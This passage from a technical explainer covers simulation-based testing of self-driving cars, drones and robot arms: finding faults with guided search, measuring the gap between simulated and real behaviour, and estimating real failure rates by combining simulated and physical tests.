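The difference between 10% and 42% overstates the saving because the 900 simulations don't include the 2,716 that produced the data for the network. Together, the 3,616 simulations produced 640 critical results, or 18%. At its original rate, the random generator would have found about 353 in the same number. The guided method still found many more, and its advantage would grow if a developer reused the network on more missions. But neither calculation is a fair comparison, because the random tests used a different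 flight path from the guided ones. For a fair comparison, Shrinah and colleagues would have needed to run the random generator on the same three missions.

The network's predictions were also less accurate on scenarios unlike its training data. Its typical error was 0.5 metres on scenarios similar to that data but 1.46 metres, almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold, on a mission where the drone crossed the obstacle area three times. The mission with a single crossing had an error of 0.71 metres and the highest share of critical results, at 49%.

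The number of critical results may be a poor measure of how many different faults the search found. Under the 2026 rules of an international drone-testing competition, the method produced the most varied obstacle layouts of the four tools compared, but the drone's flight paths ranked third in variety on one mission and last on the other two. The researchers suggest that the obstacles may have been too small, or too restricted in where they could be placed, to change the drone's route much.

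### When the search finds a fault in the simulator

The main problem with all these methods is that a fault in the simulator raises the danger score in the same way as a fault in the car. Suppose a bug places a pedestrian inside the car's bumper in one of every million random scenarios. Random testing will rarely trigger it, but a guided search that finds it will give it the highest danger score and may produce hundreds of variations on it. Engineers then have to sort through impossible failures to find the real ones.

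One defence is to limit the search to plausible events. The program can reject scenarios that fall below a minimum probability, or in which a pedestrian runs faster than a person can. Surrealist can start from a simulated reconstruction of a real flight and change it gradually, so its tests stay close to what happened. But these limits constrain the scenario, not the simulator's physics. If gentle braking triggers a bug in the tyre model, the limits won't exclude the run, because every event in it is ordinary. Adaptive stress testing may even rank that failure above a real one.

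Engineers can catch some of these bugs by rerunning the failure with smaller time steps. If two objects collided only because the simulator moved them too far in a single step, the collision will probably disappear. For other failures, someone who knows the system has to examine what happened.

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested software for search-and-rescue drones by *fuzzing*, which means trying large numbers of partly random inputs. Their program changed the drone's flight mode at awkward moments, with different delays and disturbances. The 11,160 tests took 248 hours and produced 77 failed runs. Software grouped similar failures and selected the most typical and least typical run from each group. It then ran more tests similar to these to find which conditions caused the failure. This left 11 cases,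 whose logs the system's lead software architect inspected with one of the researchers in two meetings.

Eight of the cases were real faults in the drone's software or its autopilot. For example, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take control early in take-off. This happened in all 20 runs when the command came in the first second, in 65% of runs when it came one to five seconds in, and never after that. The developers' usual testing had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months. The researchers field-tested six of the eight on a physical drone, leaving out one that could have caused a crash and one that depended on GPS conditions they couldn't control.

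The other three cases were false alarms caused by the pass or fail rule, not the simulator. The rule expected one flight mode, but the autopilot reported another with similar behaviour. The team corrected the rule to prevent the same false alarms. A search can therefore find false failures caused by a bad rule as easily as those caused by bad simulated physics, so reviewers should check both.

Agreement between simulators can reduce the number of cases that need review. Stocco describes an approach called *digital siblings*, which uses a search to generate tests in two general-purpose simulators, runs each simulator's tests in the other, and combines the results. The researchers compared these results with those of a *digital twin*, a simulator that copies one particular vehicle. For a driving model called Chauffeur, the combined results had a correlation of 0.94 with the twin's, compared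 with 0.74 and 0.79 for the individual simulators. For a model called Epoch, the combined correlation was only 0.59, though still higher than either simulator's own.

A *simulator ensemble* runs every candidate in both simulators during the search itself and favours those that fail in both, so a bug in one simulator is less likely to misdirect the search. Stocco's results suggest that 99% of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 90% for digital siblings and 62% and 46% for the two simulators alone. If "valid" means that the simulators agree, the ensemble has a built-in advantage because it selects for agreement.

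The extra simulations take a lot of computing time. Stocco describes a way to reduce it, using a model trained to predict whether a simple simulator will agree with a detailed one. When the model predicts agreement with high confidence, the search uses only the simple simulator. Otherwise, it runs the detailed one too.

Two simulators can still share a mistake, especially if their developers made the same simplifying assumptions. A real failure can also appear in only one of them. For example, if only one simulator models spray from a wet road, the car may fail to detect a cyclist only in that simulator. Developers should therefore investigate such a failure, with a physical test if necessary, before they dismiss it as a false alarm.

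## Measuring how far simulated behaviour differs from real behaviour

Agreement between two simulators is only indirect evidence that either matches reality. To find out how far to trust a simulator, a developer has to repeat some of its tests with a physical system and compare the results. The developer may have only a few dozen of these physical tests, and so has to choose and analyse them carefully.

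### Matching simulated and physical tests

A comparison of simulated and real behaviour should start from the specific claim that the simulation is meant to support. In their 2026 review of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that finding failures, comparing versions of a system, passing or failing it, and estimating its risk on the road all need different evidence. For example, a simulator that makes every car's brakes 10% too weak will probably still show which of two braking systems stops sooner, but it will also fail some cars that would have stopped in time in reality.

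Suppose the claim is that if the car stops for a pedestrian in the simulator, on a wet city street at up to 50 km/h, the real car will stop too. The developer could test the claim like this:

1. Choose scenarios from the whole range that the claim covers, including many that the car passed in simulation. Replaying only the simulated failures can reveal false alarms but never false confidence.
2. Run the same version of the software in both settings, with the same starting positions, speeds and pass or fail rule.
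3. Repeat each test several times, both in the simulator and on the track.
4. Measure what actually happened on the track, then simulate the test again with those measurements. If the pedestrian dummy started 0.4 seconds late, the car was more than 5 metres further along by then, and that isn't the simulator's fault.
5. Compare the sensor signals, the outputs of individual components, the car's behaviour and the verdicts.

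Repeating each test matters because comparing one simulated run with one real run can be very misleading. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran one pedestrian test five times on a track with the same settings. The car's minimum distance from the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, while the simulator had predicted 4.8 metres. Depending on which run was used for comparison, the simulator would have seemed anything from slightly too optimistic to far too pessimistic.

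This variation also limits how often any simulator's results can match those from the track. If the real car fails a scenario half the time, two real runs will have the same outcome only half the time, and even a perfect simulator couldn't match the track more often than that. So the developer should compare the rate of disagreement between simulation and reality with the rate between repeated physical runs.

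### Four levels of comparison

A simulator can match reality at one level and differ from it at the next.

| Level | What to compare in the pedestrian test | What agreement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | Camera images and lidar points from the same position | A difference in the few pixels that show the pedestrian |
| Component output | Where and when the detector reports the pedestrian, and the path that the planner chooses | Slower computing or weaker brakes in the real car |
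| System behaviour | The car's speed and path, and how close it comes to the pedestrian | A difference of 30 centimetres that decides whether the car touches the pedestrian |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | Two failures with different causes |

Some evidence suggests that image quality does not reliably predict how a system will behave. Stocco describes a study of two neural networks, pix2pix and CycleGAN, that make simulated images look more like real ones. The researchers scored the images with established quality measures and then gave them to a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping system. The scores did not consistently predict how the two systems would respond. Measures tuned to each task predicted the responses better, which makes sense because only the lane-keeping system depends on lane markings.

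Comparing behaviour is harder in a closed-loop test because small differences grow. Engineers can avoid this by giving the simulated and real cars the same recorded inputs and comparing only the part that receives them. For example, replaying the steering and throttle commands from a real drive tests the vehicle model alone. This leaves out the feedback between the parts, so a claim about the whole car also needs closed-loop comparisons.

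Whether simulated and real tests give the same verdict also depends on the rule for passing. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a common rule that checks only whether a car stays in its lane, so a simulated car that drives through a red light passes. A real car that did the same would also pass, and the developer would record a match.

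### A table of verdicts

The developer counts how often each combination of simulator and real-world verdicts occurs. In a hypothetical example, a car drives each of 100 matched scenarios once in the simulator and once on a track.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

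The verdicts agree in 90 scenarios, but a useless simulator that passed the car every time would have agreed in 87, because the real car passed 87 times. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure when most tests end in a pass.

It is better to report the two kinds of error separately. The four cases of false confidence make up 4.7% of the 85 simulated passes, a figure the developer can use to judge how much to trust a pass. They also make up 31% of the 13 real failures, which is the share the simulator missed. A report should include both percentages, because people could otherwise quote only the one that suits their view of the simulator. The six false alarms make up 40% of the simulated failures.

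Four cases are also too few to estimate the rate of false confidence precisely. If the scenarios are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12% of simulated passes.

The choice of scenarios can change these figures greatly. Suppose 20 of the 100 scenarios were close to the boundary between passing and failing, and eight of the ten disagreements were among them. The simulator would then have agreed with the track in 78 of the 80 routine scenarios (98%) but only 12 of the 20 borderline ones (60%). By changing the mixture, a developer could get an overall figure anywhere from 60% to 98%. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the full table and separating routine scenarios from borderline ones. For the same reason, a table of scenarios from a guided search doesn't describe ordinary traffic, and turning such results into a real failure rate requires further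 statistical work.

### Measuring the distance between two drives

Each pair of verdicts provides very little information, so developers also measure how far apart the two drives were. The simplest measure is the average distance between the simulated and real cars at the same moment,

(1/T) Σ ‖x_sim(t) − x_real(t)‖,

where x_sim(t) and x_real(t) are the two positions at time step *t* and T is the number of steps. This measure is very sensitive to timing. If two cars follow exactly the same path at 50 km/h but one is half a second behind, the average error is almost 7 metres.

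The *Fréchet distance* ignores timing and compares the shapes of the paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. It suits a lane-keeping test, where the question is whether the car took the same line. It is less suited to the pedestrian test, because a car that arrives two seconds later may meet the pedestrian in a different place.

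Other measures fall between these two. *Dynamic time warping* pairs each moment of one drive with a similar moment of the other and averages the remaining differences, so a brief deviation hardly affects the result. The *Skorokhod distance* is the largest deviation between the drives, counting shifts in time as well as in space. With metres and seconds as the units, two otherwise identical drives have a Skorokhod distance of 1 whether they are 1 metre apart at one point or 1 second apart throughout.

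*Correlation* measures whether simulated and real results rise and fall together across many scenarios. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that scenarios which are dangerous in the simulator tend to be dangerous on the track. But a constant error does not affect correlation. If the simulated car always stops 1 metre further from the pedestrian than the real car would, the correlation is 1, yet the real car would hit the pedestrian in any scenario where the simulated car stops 60 centimetres away.

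### Replaying simulated tests on a track

Fremont and colleagues carried out most of this procedure with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They first built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. A run was unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, a distance that extends 40 centimetres beyond the front bumper.

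The researchers simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2% were unsafe. The researchers picked two unsafe versions, three that were safe but close to unsafe settings, and two that were safe by a wide margin. They ran these seven on the track a total of 23 times, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

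| | Safe track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five versions that were safe in simulation | 14 | 1 |
| Two versions that were unsafe in simulation | 3 | 5 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the bottom row, the car hit the dummy. Simulation was useful for choosing the track tests, since tests chosen at random would mostly have been uneventful. Setting up the equipment took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day, so uneventful runs would have wasted a lot of staff time.

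The top row is weaker evidence that a simulated pass is reliable. Even if the runs were independent, one unsafe run in 15 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. They weren't fully independent, because they came from only five versions. The unsafe run was also hard to predict from distance alone. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven versions, but on the track it came within 1.94 metres. The researchers had classed this version as marginal because similar settings were unsafe. A developer should probably check how small adjustments to the settings change the simulated result, as well as the margin in a single run.

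Each of the two versions was safe in some track runs and unsafe in others, so the three safe runs in the bottom row can't simply be called false alarms. Part of the variation came from the track equipment. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ended.

To remove this effect, the researchers measured the timing in four of the track runs and simulated each run five more times with the measured values. The Skorokhod distance between the real and simulated drives was still between 5 and 11, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations, so the simulator's own variation doesn't explain the gap. The real car's variation might explain some of it, but there is no equivalent figure for repeated track runs. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly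 model a slight uphill slope.

The team then looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, the planner kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going ahead. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so it is unclear whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons. Engineers need to know this to fix the fault, because a correction to the planner wouldn't help a car that had not detected the pedestrian.

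### One small car in four settings

Track experiments like this one reveal a gap but make it hard to tell which part of the simulator causes it. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) replaced the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. They used both a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle with a camera and depth sensor, and a digital twin of the car and its indoor tracks.

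They tested the same driving software in four settings:

- **Software in the loop:** the car, the room and the sensor data were all simulated.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car moved around the room, but its software received simulated sensor data. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car about 100 times per second, and the simulator moved the virtual car to the same position.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car used its own sensors, and the simulator inserted virtual obstacles into the data.
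- **Real world:** the car, the sensors and the obstacles were all real.

The car ran two driving systems. One was end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands. The researchers had trained it on 50 laps of real driving. The other was modular, using the depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planning a path around them.

Each system had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections and were visible well in advance. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. A third course was in a different room, with an unfamiliar background and floor. A run failed if the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

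| System and course | Failures in the real world | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
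| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Testing on the easy course alone would have missed the simulator's errors, because all four settings agreed perfectly there. In pure simulation, the end-to-end system failed on the hard course, where the real car succeeded every time, but passed in the new room, where the real car failed every time. A fixed safety margin couldn't correct these errors, because the simulator underestimated the system's performance in one room and overestimated it in the other.

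The paths followed the same pattern. For the end-to-end system on the hard course, the Fréchet distance from the real path was 3.25 metres with software in the loop, 3.55 with vehicle in the loop and 0.30 in mixed reality. For the modular system, the distances were 1.37, 1.49 and 0.84 metres. These differences are large for a track of about 4 metres by 4.

The researchers also measured the car's movement separately, by replaying commands from real runs on the simulated car. Its turning radius was just under 1 metre in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The researchers suspect that someone calibrated the twin using only right turns. The paper also reports that, under the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% too far but its average speed was 70% too low. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the steering result is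 easier to rely on.

Putting the real vehicle in the loop removed almost all of these movement errors, because the simulator was now copying the position of a real car. The end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the hard course, so the test result was still wrong. This suggests that the simulated images were the cause.

Mixed-reality images were much closer to real ones than simulated images were. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images scored 0.21 and mixed ones 0.93. The average error in the depth data fell from about 11 centimetres to 4. Some of this improvement is automatic, since a mixed image is a real photograph except for the virtual obstacle. But the obstacle has to appear in the right place, and this worked less well at a distance. For one obstacle 120 centimetres away, the outlines of the virtual and real versions overlapped by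 90%. For two obstacles 160 centimetres away and off to the sides, they overlapped by only 29%.

In a further test of the modular system on the hard course, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the path in pure simulation came within 0.25 metres of the real one. This confirmed that the planner and the simulated car's movement were adequate, and that the four real failures came from perception errors the simulator hadn't reproduced.

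Mixed reality looks like the best of the three substitutes. It is also safer than a full physical test because the car can't damage a virtual obstacle, but it still needs a car, a room and someone to run the tests in real time. The paper suggests using pure simulation for early and broad testing, then repeating critical cases with more real parts.

The real and mixed results matched exactly, but four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the two settings could still differ considerably. The researchers acknowledge that the car was small, the courses were simple and the simulated images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. The end-to-end system had learned only from real images, which probably made the simulated ones particularly difficult for it. A full-size car in a better simulator might show the same kinds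 of error at very different rates.

### What 235 studies compared

Experiments that follow an error from the sensors to the verdict seem uncommon. For their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measured the reality gap in driving tests or tried to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) tried to reduce it, including 76 that also measured it. The other 56 only measured it.

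More than half of the studies, 132, compared simulation directly with matching real data or real tests. The reviewers sorted the measures used into four families: sensor and perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one family, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Only 34 studies measured safety outcomes, the fewest for any family, while 107 measured sensor or perception data.

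The published studies therefore provide much more evidence on whether simulators produce realistic data than on whether they produce correct test results. A developer who reads that a new method makes simulated lidar 40% more accurate will usually not learn how many test results it would change. Outsiders can rarely work this out themselves, because 188 of the studies reported no public code, data or other material.

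The other 174 studies were not necessarily poor. If a team claims only that its model reproduces how rain weakens a lidar signal, measuring the signal may be enough. A study that uses several families can still be weak, because a team can measure image quality and collision rates without testing whether one affects the other. The reviewers say their data can't show how many studies established such a link.

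A direct comparison doesn't always require a moving vehicle, since it may use recorded images. In 55 studies, every part of the reference for the comparison was real, from the street to the car's controls, and 50 of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. The search covered only peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards. Robotaxi companies may have made thousands of matched comparisons that they never published, so the review shows how little outsiders can check but doesn't measure how much work the companies have done.

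### Ranking robots in a generated video

Robot arms are relatively easy to compare with their simulations, because a team can repeat a physical test hundreds of times on a table. Researchers often test several control policies and check whether they rank in the same order in simulation as in physical tests. That ranking may be all a developer needs when choosing between versions.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind, tested this with a learned world model instead of a conventional simulator, which can take months to match to real camera images. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot data so that it could generate the views from the robot's four cameras. Each policy ran in a closed loop with this model for eight seconds, then a person watched the video and decided whether the robot had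 completed its task.

The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. One task was to put grapes in a particular compartment of a box. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. The study included more than 1,600 physical trials, counting later tests in unfamiliar scenes.

To score the rankings, the team used a measure from Li and colleagues (2024), the *mean maximum rank violation*. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*, the measure is

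MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j),

where v(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 if it puts them in the right order. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking. Confusing two policies that are almost equally good costs very little.

For example, suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time in real tests, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator ranks the last two policies in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.05, so the score is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. The correlation between real and predicted rates is 0.91. The simulator does well by both measures, even though every prediction is 20 to 30 percentage points too low.

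The video model's results followed this pattern. In familiar scenes, it ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low. A developer could reasonably use the model to choose the best version of a policy, but not to state how often that version would succeed.

The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. An image-editing model changed a photograph of the table by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. The video model predicted that the toys would affect the strongest policy least, the cloth more, and the new object most. Physical trials of that policy gave a similar ranking, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but with only four conditions,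 there would be a 7% chance of a correlation that high even if the predictions and results were unrelated.

New objects were difficult for every policy, so the real success rates were all low and the policies were harder to rank. The videos still showed why the strongest policy was failing. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for instance, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. The team also generated scenes with hazards, looked for unsafe behaviour in the videos and reproduced some of it with the real robot.

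These results may not hold more widely. All eight policies were variants of one model, and the familiar scenes resembled the training data of both the policies and the video model. A simulator that can rank similar policies in familiar scenes might do worse with policies that work differently. Google DeepMind also developed both the policies and the simulator.

Success rates also don't show which individual trials the simulator predicted incorrectly. If a policy succeeds in 40 of 80 simulated trials and 56 of the 80 matching real ones, the simulator seems conservative. But all 24 real failures could be in trials that succeeded in simulation. Checking this requires a table that pairs each trial's simulated and real results.

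## Estimating real failure rates from simulated and physical tests

Before releasing a self-driving car, a developer needs to know how often it will fail on the road. The failure rate in simulated tests can't be used directly, because dangerous situations are usually far more common in these tests than in ordinary driving, and the simulator gets some of them wrong. The developer has to weight the results by how often each situation occurs on the road, then use physical tests to correct for the simulator's errors.

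### Weighting each type of scenario

Suppose the developer sorts everything the car might encounter into types of scenario. The real failure rate is then

p = Σ wₛ pₛ,

where wₛ is the share of real encounters that belong to type *s*, and pₛ is the chance that the car fails in one of them. An encounter here is a stretch of driving about as long as one simulated run. The numbers below are invented.

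| Scenario type | Share of encounters | Failures per million such encounters | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 98.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 per million |
| Pedestrian steps out, dry road | 1% | 50 | 0.5 per million |
| Pedestrian steps out, wet road | 0.1% | 1,400 | 1.4 per million |
| All encounters | 100% | | 2.0 per million |

Pedestrians on wet roads account for one encounter in 1,000 but 70% of the failures. If the developer ran ten million simulations in natural proportions, only about 10,000 would involve a pedestrian on a wet road, and about 14 of those would end in failure. Running a million simulations of that type alone would produce about 1,400 failures, and the developer could multiply the failure rate by 0.001, the type's share of all encounters. This applies the idea behind importance sampling to whole types of scenario.

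The formula requires knowing how often each situation occurs, which a guided search doesn't measure. If a search finds that the car fails when a parked bus hides a crossing, the developer can't include that failure in the failure rate without estimating how often cars encounter such a crossing.

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, use a version of the formula that also multiplies each term by the consequences of a crash. The sum is then a risk of injury, which is more useful if some failures cause only minor damage. They suggest estimating how often scenarios occur from data that vehicles upload as they drive.

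### Three sources of error

The estimate of 2 per million can be wrong because the frequencies or the simulated outcomes are wrong, or because a type of scenario is missing.

Frequencies often vary by place. If the developer measured them in a dry city and the car will drive in one where pedestrians step out on wet roads twice as often, the real failure rate is about 3.4 per million, even if the car and the simulator are both as good as the developer believed.

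An inaccurate tyre model could have the same effect. If the simulator gives the wet road too much grip, and the real car fails there twice as often as the simulated one, the real rate is again 3.4 per million. A developer who later observes that rate on the road can't tell from the total alone whether to correct the weather data or the tyre model.

If a type of scenario is missing from the table, the developer has in effect assumed that it never occurs or that the car always handles it. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite and regard collecting enough of them, including improbable ones, as a key challenge. They don't think any organisation can do this alone, and they describe European projects that let developers search several organisations' scenario databases at once.

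### Why more runs don't help

Suppose the developer runs ten million simulations in the natural proportions and the car fails 20 times. The estimated failure rate is 2 per million simulations, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.1. This interval accounts only for the sampling error that comes from observing just 20 failures.

Now suppose that 1 real encounter in 100,000 is of a kind the simulator lacks, and that the car fails in half of those. They add

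0.00001 × 0.5 = 5 per million,

which brings the real rate to about 7 per million, more than twice the upper end of the interval. If the developer runs a hundred times as many simulations, the car will fail about 2,000 times, and the interval will narrow to about 1.9 to 2.1. The developer will be much more certain of a number that is still too low by 5 per million.

It would be better to report the sampling interval separately from a range for the other errors. The developer can calculate this range by varying the doubtful inputs. For instance, if the wet-road share could plausibly be twice as high, the developer should report that the rate could be 3.4 per million for that reason alone.

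### Emergency scenes

Driverless cars can still handle some situations badly after they enter public use. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety agency, wrote to developers of these cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented multiple cases in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to things like flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that such scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases".

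CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* notes that NHTSA named no companies and described no specific incidents. It also cites local media reports that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in late May.

The letter doesn't describe how the companies had tested their cars, so it is not evidence that simulation caused these failures. A developer may have left emergency scenes out of its tests, simulated them badly, or found the problem and released the car anyway. NHTSA also gave no rate, so the letter can't fill a row of the table.

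Emergency scenes show how easily a type of scenario can seem covered when it isn't. A developer might simulate a fire engine parked across a lane, while a real scene might also have smoke, hoses on the road and a police officer waving the car back the way it came. If the test counts only collisions as failures, a car that stops in front of a fire engine passes, so even a perfect simulation of the scene would not raise the estimated failure rate.

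The law firm Holland & Knight explains in a Mondaq article (2026) that the letter is not a binding rule. But a bill later introduced in Congress would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars must support emergency responders. This could give developers a clearer rule for judging simulated emergency scenes.

Developers can estimate how common unforeseen scenarios are, even though they can't list them. Suppose a developer sorts a million recorded encounters into types and finds ten types that occur exactly once. Dividing the number of types seen once by the number of encounters gives the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet in the log, here 10 in a million. If the car failed in every such encounter, these failures would add 10 per million encounters to its failure rate. The estimate depends on how finely the developer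 sorts the encounters, and it applies only to driving like that in the log, so developers can't use a log from Phoenix to estimate how often a car in Boston will meet new types of encounters.

### Correcting simulated tests with physical ones

Physical tests can correct errors in simulated outcomes, but they are expensive. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, says that reporting a single success rate with a worst-case uncertainty of ±10 percentage points takes about 100 physical trials. Developers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of trials by combining them with simulation.

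Suppose a car passes 90% of 1,000 simulated scenarios. The developer also runs 100 other scenarios both in the simulator and on a track, choosing them at random from the same population. The car passes 88 of these in the simulator and 80 on the track, so the simulator was too optimistic by 8 percentage points. The developer subtracts this from the 90% and estimates the real pass rate at 82%. In general,

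estimate = (1/k) Σ Gⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − Gᵢ),

where the first sum covers the *k* simulation-only tests and the second covers the *n* matched tests. *F* is a real result and *G* a simulated one.

The track tests alone would have given a pass rate of 80%. The combined estimate is 82% because the car passed 88% of the matched scenarios in the simulator, compared with 90% of the others. This suggests that the track scenarios were slightly harder than average, and the correction allows for that. A constant error in the simulator cancels out. If the simulated pass rates were 5 points too high in every batch, the difference between them would still be 2 points, and the estimate would still be 82%.

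Statisticians call a simulated result used in this way a *control variate*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a closely related method for combining machine-learning predictions with a smaller set of real measurements. The method's confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, though bad predictions make the intervals wider.

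The developer can also give the simulator less influence by multiplying every simulated result by a coefficient λ:

estimate = (λ/k) Σ Gⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − λGᵢ).

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With λ at 0.5, the estimate in the example is 45% + (80% − 44%) = 81%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any fixed λ gives an estimate that is correct on average, even when the predictions are biased. λ affects only how much the estimate varies from one batch of tests to the next.

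### How much the correction is worth

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real results in the matched tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) Var(F),

where Var(F) is the variance of the individual real results. With unlimited simulation, *k*/(*k* + *n*) approaches 1, so the variance falls by the factor 1 − ρ² compared with using the physical tests alone. One hundred matched tests are then worth 100/(1 − ρ²) ordinary physical tests.

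| Correlation | Variance left with unlimited simulation | Worth of 100 matched tests, unlimited simulation | Worth with 1,000 simulation-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 | 239 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1,026 | 557 |

A simulator may usually give the right verdict even if its verdicts correlate only modestly with those from physical tests. In the earlier hypothetical table of 100 matched tests, the simulator and track verdicts were the same 90 times, but their correlation was only 0.59. Those 100 matched tests would be worth about 153 physical ones.

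With a poor simulator, leaving λ at 1 can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the simulator. If simulated and real results are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their differences is 1.4 times the variance of the real results. Even with unlimited simulation, 100 matched tests would then give only as much precision as about 71 physical tests alone. With λ at 1 and equal spreads, the correction helps only if the correlation is above 0.5.

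### Savings with robot arms

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method SureSim. They tested it on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used software to make 3D models of about 120 real objects, each from a single image, and added more than 2,100 objects from an existing library for simulation only.

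The researchers first tested how well a policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate coped with other objects. The robot tried each object in five positions and got a score from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. A tiny shift in an object's position can change whether the robot drops it, so they simulated 20 slightly different versions of each position and averaged the results.

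With 60 matched objects and 700 simulation-only ones, the correlation was 0.72. The confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers could have matched the precision of physical testing alone with over 25% fewer physical trials.

They then tested a general-purpose policy called π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. With objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

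Apparently, much of the correlation came from one position that was difficult in both the simulator and reality. Within the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which trials would go badly. A correlation therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as the simulator. A developer who measures it across easy and hard scenarios can't assume that it holds among the hard ones.

The savings were also smaller than the formula allows. With the best λ and unlimited simulation, the saving is ρ², which would be 52% for the first policy and 35% for the second. Badithela and colleagues effectively left λ at 1 and used wider but safer confidence intervals, which hold for small samples without assuming how the results are distributed. Adding simulations helped only up to a point, and for π0 the gain levelled off after about 500.

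*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which presents the robot-testing framework MetaFine, compares the method's estimates with results from a much larger set of physical tests. A robot arm had to grasp an E-shaped object. For each of two policies, the researchers ran three batches of 20 matched tests, 1,000 further simulations and 300 separate physical trials.

| Policy | 20 physical tests alone, three batches | Combined with simulation | 300 physical tests |
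|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
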